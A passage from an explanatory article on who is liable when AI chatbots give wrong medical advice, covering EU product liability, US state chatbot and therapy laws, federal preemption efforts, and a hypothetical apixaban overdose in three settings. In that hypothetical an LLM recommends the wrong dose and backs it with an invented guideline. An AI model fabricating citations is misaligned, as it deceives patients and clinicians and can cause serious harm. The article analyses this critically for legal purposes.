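A claim over medical advice could still fail. The directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

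OpenAI could compare a wrong dose from ChatGPT to the horseradish column. The comparison is weak, because the newspaper only printed a person's advice, whereas software generates a chatbot's answer and the directive expressly covers software. But the Court of Justice would have to decide whether the comparison holds. Its decision would matter more because the European Commission listed its separate proposal on AI liability for withdrawal in 2025, which leaves national negligence law as the main alternative.

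### State laws from 2025 and 2026

American states have passed many laws on health chatbots, but most regulate what a chatbot may claim to be or who may offer therapy. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, states introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI in 2026, none of which had passed by the summer. A failed Louisiana bill would have classified chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable.

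| State | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada (AB 406) | July 2025 | Nobody may present AI as able to provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois (HB 1806) | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may not make therapeutic decisions |
| California (AB 489) | January 2026 | AI may not imply that a licensed person is giving the care or advice |
| Texas (TRAIGA) | January 2026 | Health care practitioners must tell patients when they use AI |
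| Vermont | June 2026 | Companies may not offer mental health services to the public without a professional, except in approved research |
| Maine | July 2026 | AI may not provide therapy; professionals may use it only for support |
| Colorado | August 2026 | As in Maine, with written consent before AI records a session |

California's AB 489 applies to both developers and deployers, and the state's licensing boards enforce it. It covers a product's advertising as well as what the product tells users. The law addresses deception about who is giving medical advice, not the quality of the advice. A chatbot would violate it by calling itself "Dr" or giving a false licence number, but not by telling a woman she had a bladder infection and should take nitrofurantoin, provided it didn't suggest that a licensed person was advising her.

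Illinois goes further for mental health. Its law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work but bars anyone from offering AI therapy to the public, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it doesn't offer therapy, even if people use the chatbot for that purpose. This resembles the argument over intended use in device law, and the state would find it similarly hard to answer.

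*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five states that followed Illinois and Nevada this year. Manatt Health's summer update reports that states had enacted twelve chatbot laws in 2026, ten of which require operators to detect signs of self-harm or a crisis and respond appropriately. Several proposals to stop chatbots from posing as any kind of licensed health professional had failed or stalled. Lawmakers have so far acted mainly on mental health and children, so a dangerous answer about chest pain receives less attention than one about depression.

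California may have filled part of this gap. A second bill sent to the governor, AB 1979, would apply the state's medical confidentiality rules to consumer health chatbots that access medical records. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, California already bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither measure makes a developer liable for a wrong answer.

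### The executive order and Congress

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order can't repeal those laws by itself. The Department of Justice has to persuade a court to block them, or Congress has to pass a law that overrides them.

The order had produced only one lawsuit by the summer of 2026, according to Manatt Health. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on AI discrimination, and a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one in May. The Commerce Department was due to publish a list of burdensome state laws by 11 March but had not done so. None of the therapy laws in the table appears to have faced a federal challenge, though companies may hesitate to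 rely on rules that could change.

Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in May that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in health care, and that still appears to be true. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. It would not block state laws on the use of AI or laws that apply to everyone, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would require developers to take reasonable care, make developers and deployers share liability for foreseeable harm, and let injured people sue. It would help patients more, but it would override some state AI laws.

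### One wrong dose in three settings

Xu describes an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat who needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The patient weighs 58 kilograms and has a blood creatinine level of 1.7 milligrams per decilitre, a sign of weak kidneys. The drug's US label recommends 2.5 milligrams twice a day instead of 5 for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being at least 80, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5. This patient meets all three, but an LLM recommends 5 milligrams, citing a guideline that doesn't exist, and the patient has a severe bleed.

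Suppose the patient is a woman in the United States and the same error reaches her in three ways. The table shows each party's likely position under current law.

| Setting | Developer | Hospital | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks a public chatbot | Main target, but liability is unsettled | Not involved | Not liable if the prescription was right | May lose part of her damages |
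| Her doctor uses the same chatbot unofficially | Possible, but the doctor's role is a strong defence | Probably liable if it employs the doctor | Main target | Not at fault |
| The hospital has built the model into its records system | Possible, depending on the fault | Liable if it chose, set up or monitored the system carelessly | Still liable for careless approval | Not at fault |

#### The patient asks a public chatbot

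A doctor correctly prescribes a patient 2.5 milligrams of a drug. The patient asks ChatGPT whether that is too little, enters her age, weight and test result, and starts taking two tablets at a time because of its answer. She could sue OpenAI for negligence or defective design, perhaps arguing that ChatGPT should check doses against the drug's label.

OpenAI would point to its terms and to her decision not to follow the prescription. It could also say that apixaban causes bleeding in some patients at the correct dose, so she would need medical evidence that the extra drug caused hers. Section 230 probably wouldn't help OpenAI, since the model invented the guideline. If she lost, she would bear the cost of the injury herself, because nobody else gave her the advice.

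#### The doctor uses it unofficially

Suppose the doctor instead asks the public version of ChatGPT on her own phone and prescribes 5 milligrams. The patient has never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms. The patient's simplest claim is malpractice, because the label briefly states the dose conditions and a careful doctor would have checked them. Xu considers it incomplete to blame the doctor when a false citation disguised the error. That is a fair criticism of the developer, but the doctor could easily have caught this error.

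An employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work, so the hospital might have to pay even if it had banned the chatbot. OpenAI would argue that the doctor was a learned intermediary, but she or her insurer might still try to recover some of the money from the company. She may also have broken privacy law if she entered details that identified the patient.

#### The hospital has built it into its records system

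In the third setting, the system reads the patient's age, weight and creatinine from her record and recommends 5 milligrams, and the doctor approves it with a click. The hospital now bears much more of the responsibility. It could have tested the system on patients just above and below each limit, or added a fixed rule that blocks the wrong dose, as conventional prescribing software can. The hospital also decided how many recommendations a doctor must review each hour.

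The doctor remains responsible for the prescription, but a court might judge her less harshly if the hospital's system gave her no practical chance to check the advice. Xu would move part of the liability from the doctor to the developer if the advice was wrong and potentially harmful, it rested on fabricated support, and the doctor could not feasibly verify it. The developer could argue that the hospital's own instructions or added documents caused the error. The system's records would be the best evidence of who was right.

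The contract between the hospital and the developer may decide which of them ultimately pays, so McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* advises health care providers to review their vendor contracts and malpractice cover. OpenAI's contract with hospitals disclaims liability for patients' diagnosis or treatment. Patients don't sign that contract, so it shouldn't stop them from suing OpenAI, but it could leave the hospital paying for a fault in a model it had no way to inspect.
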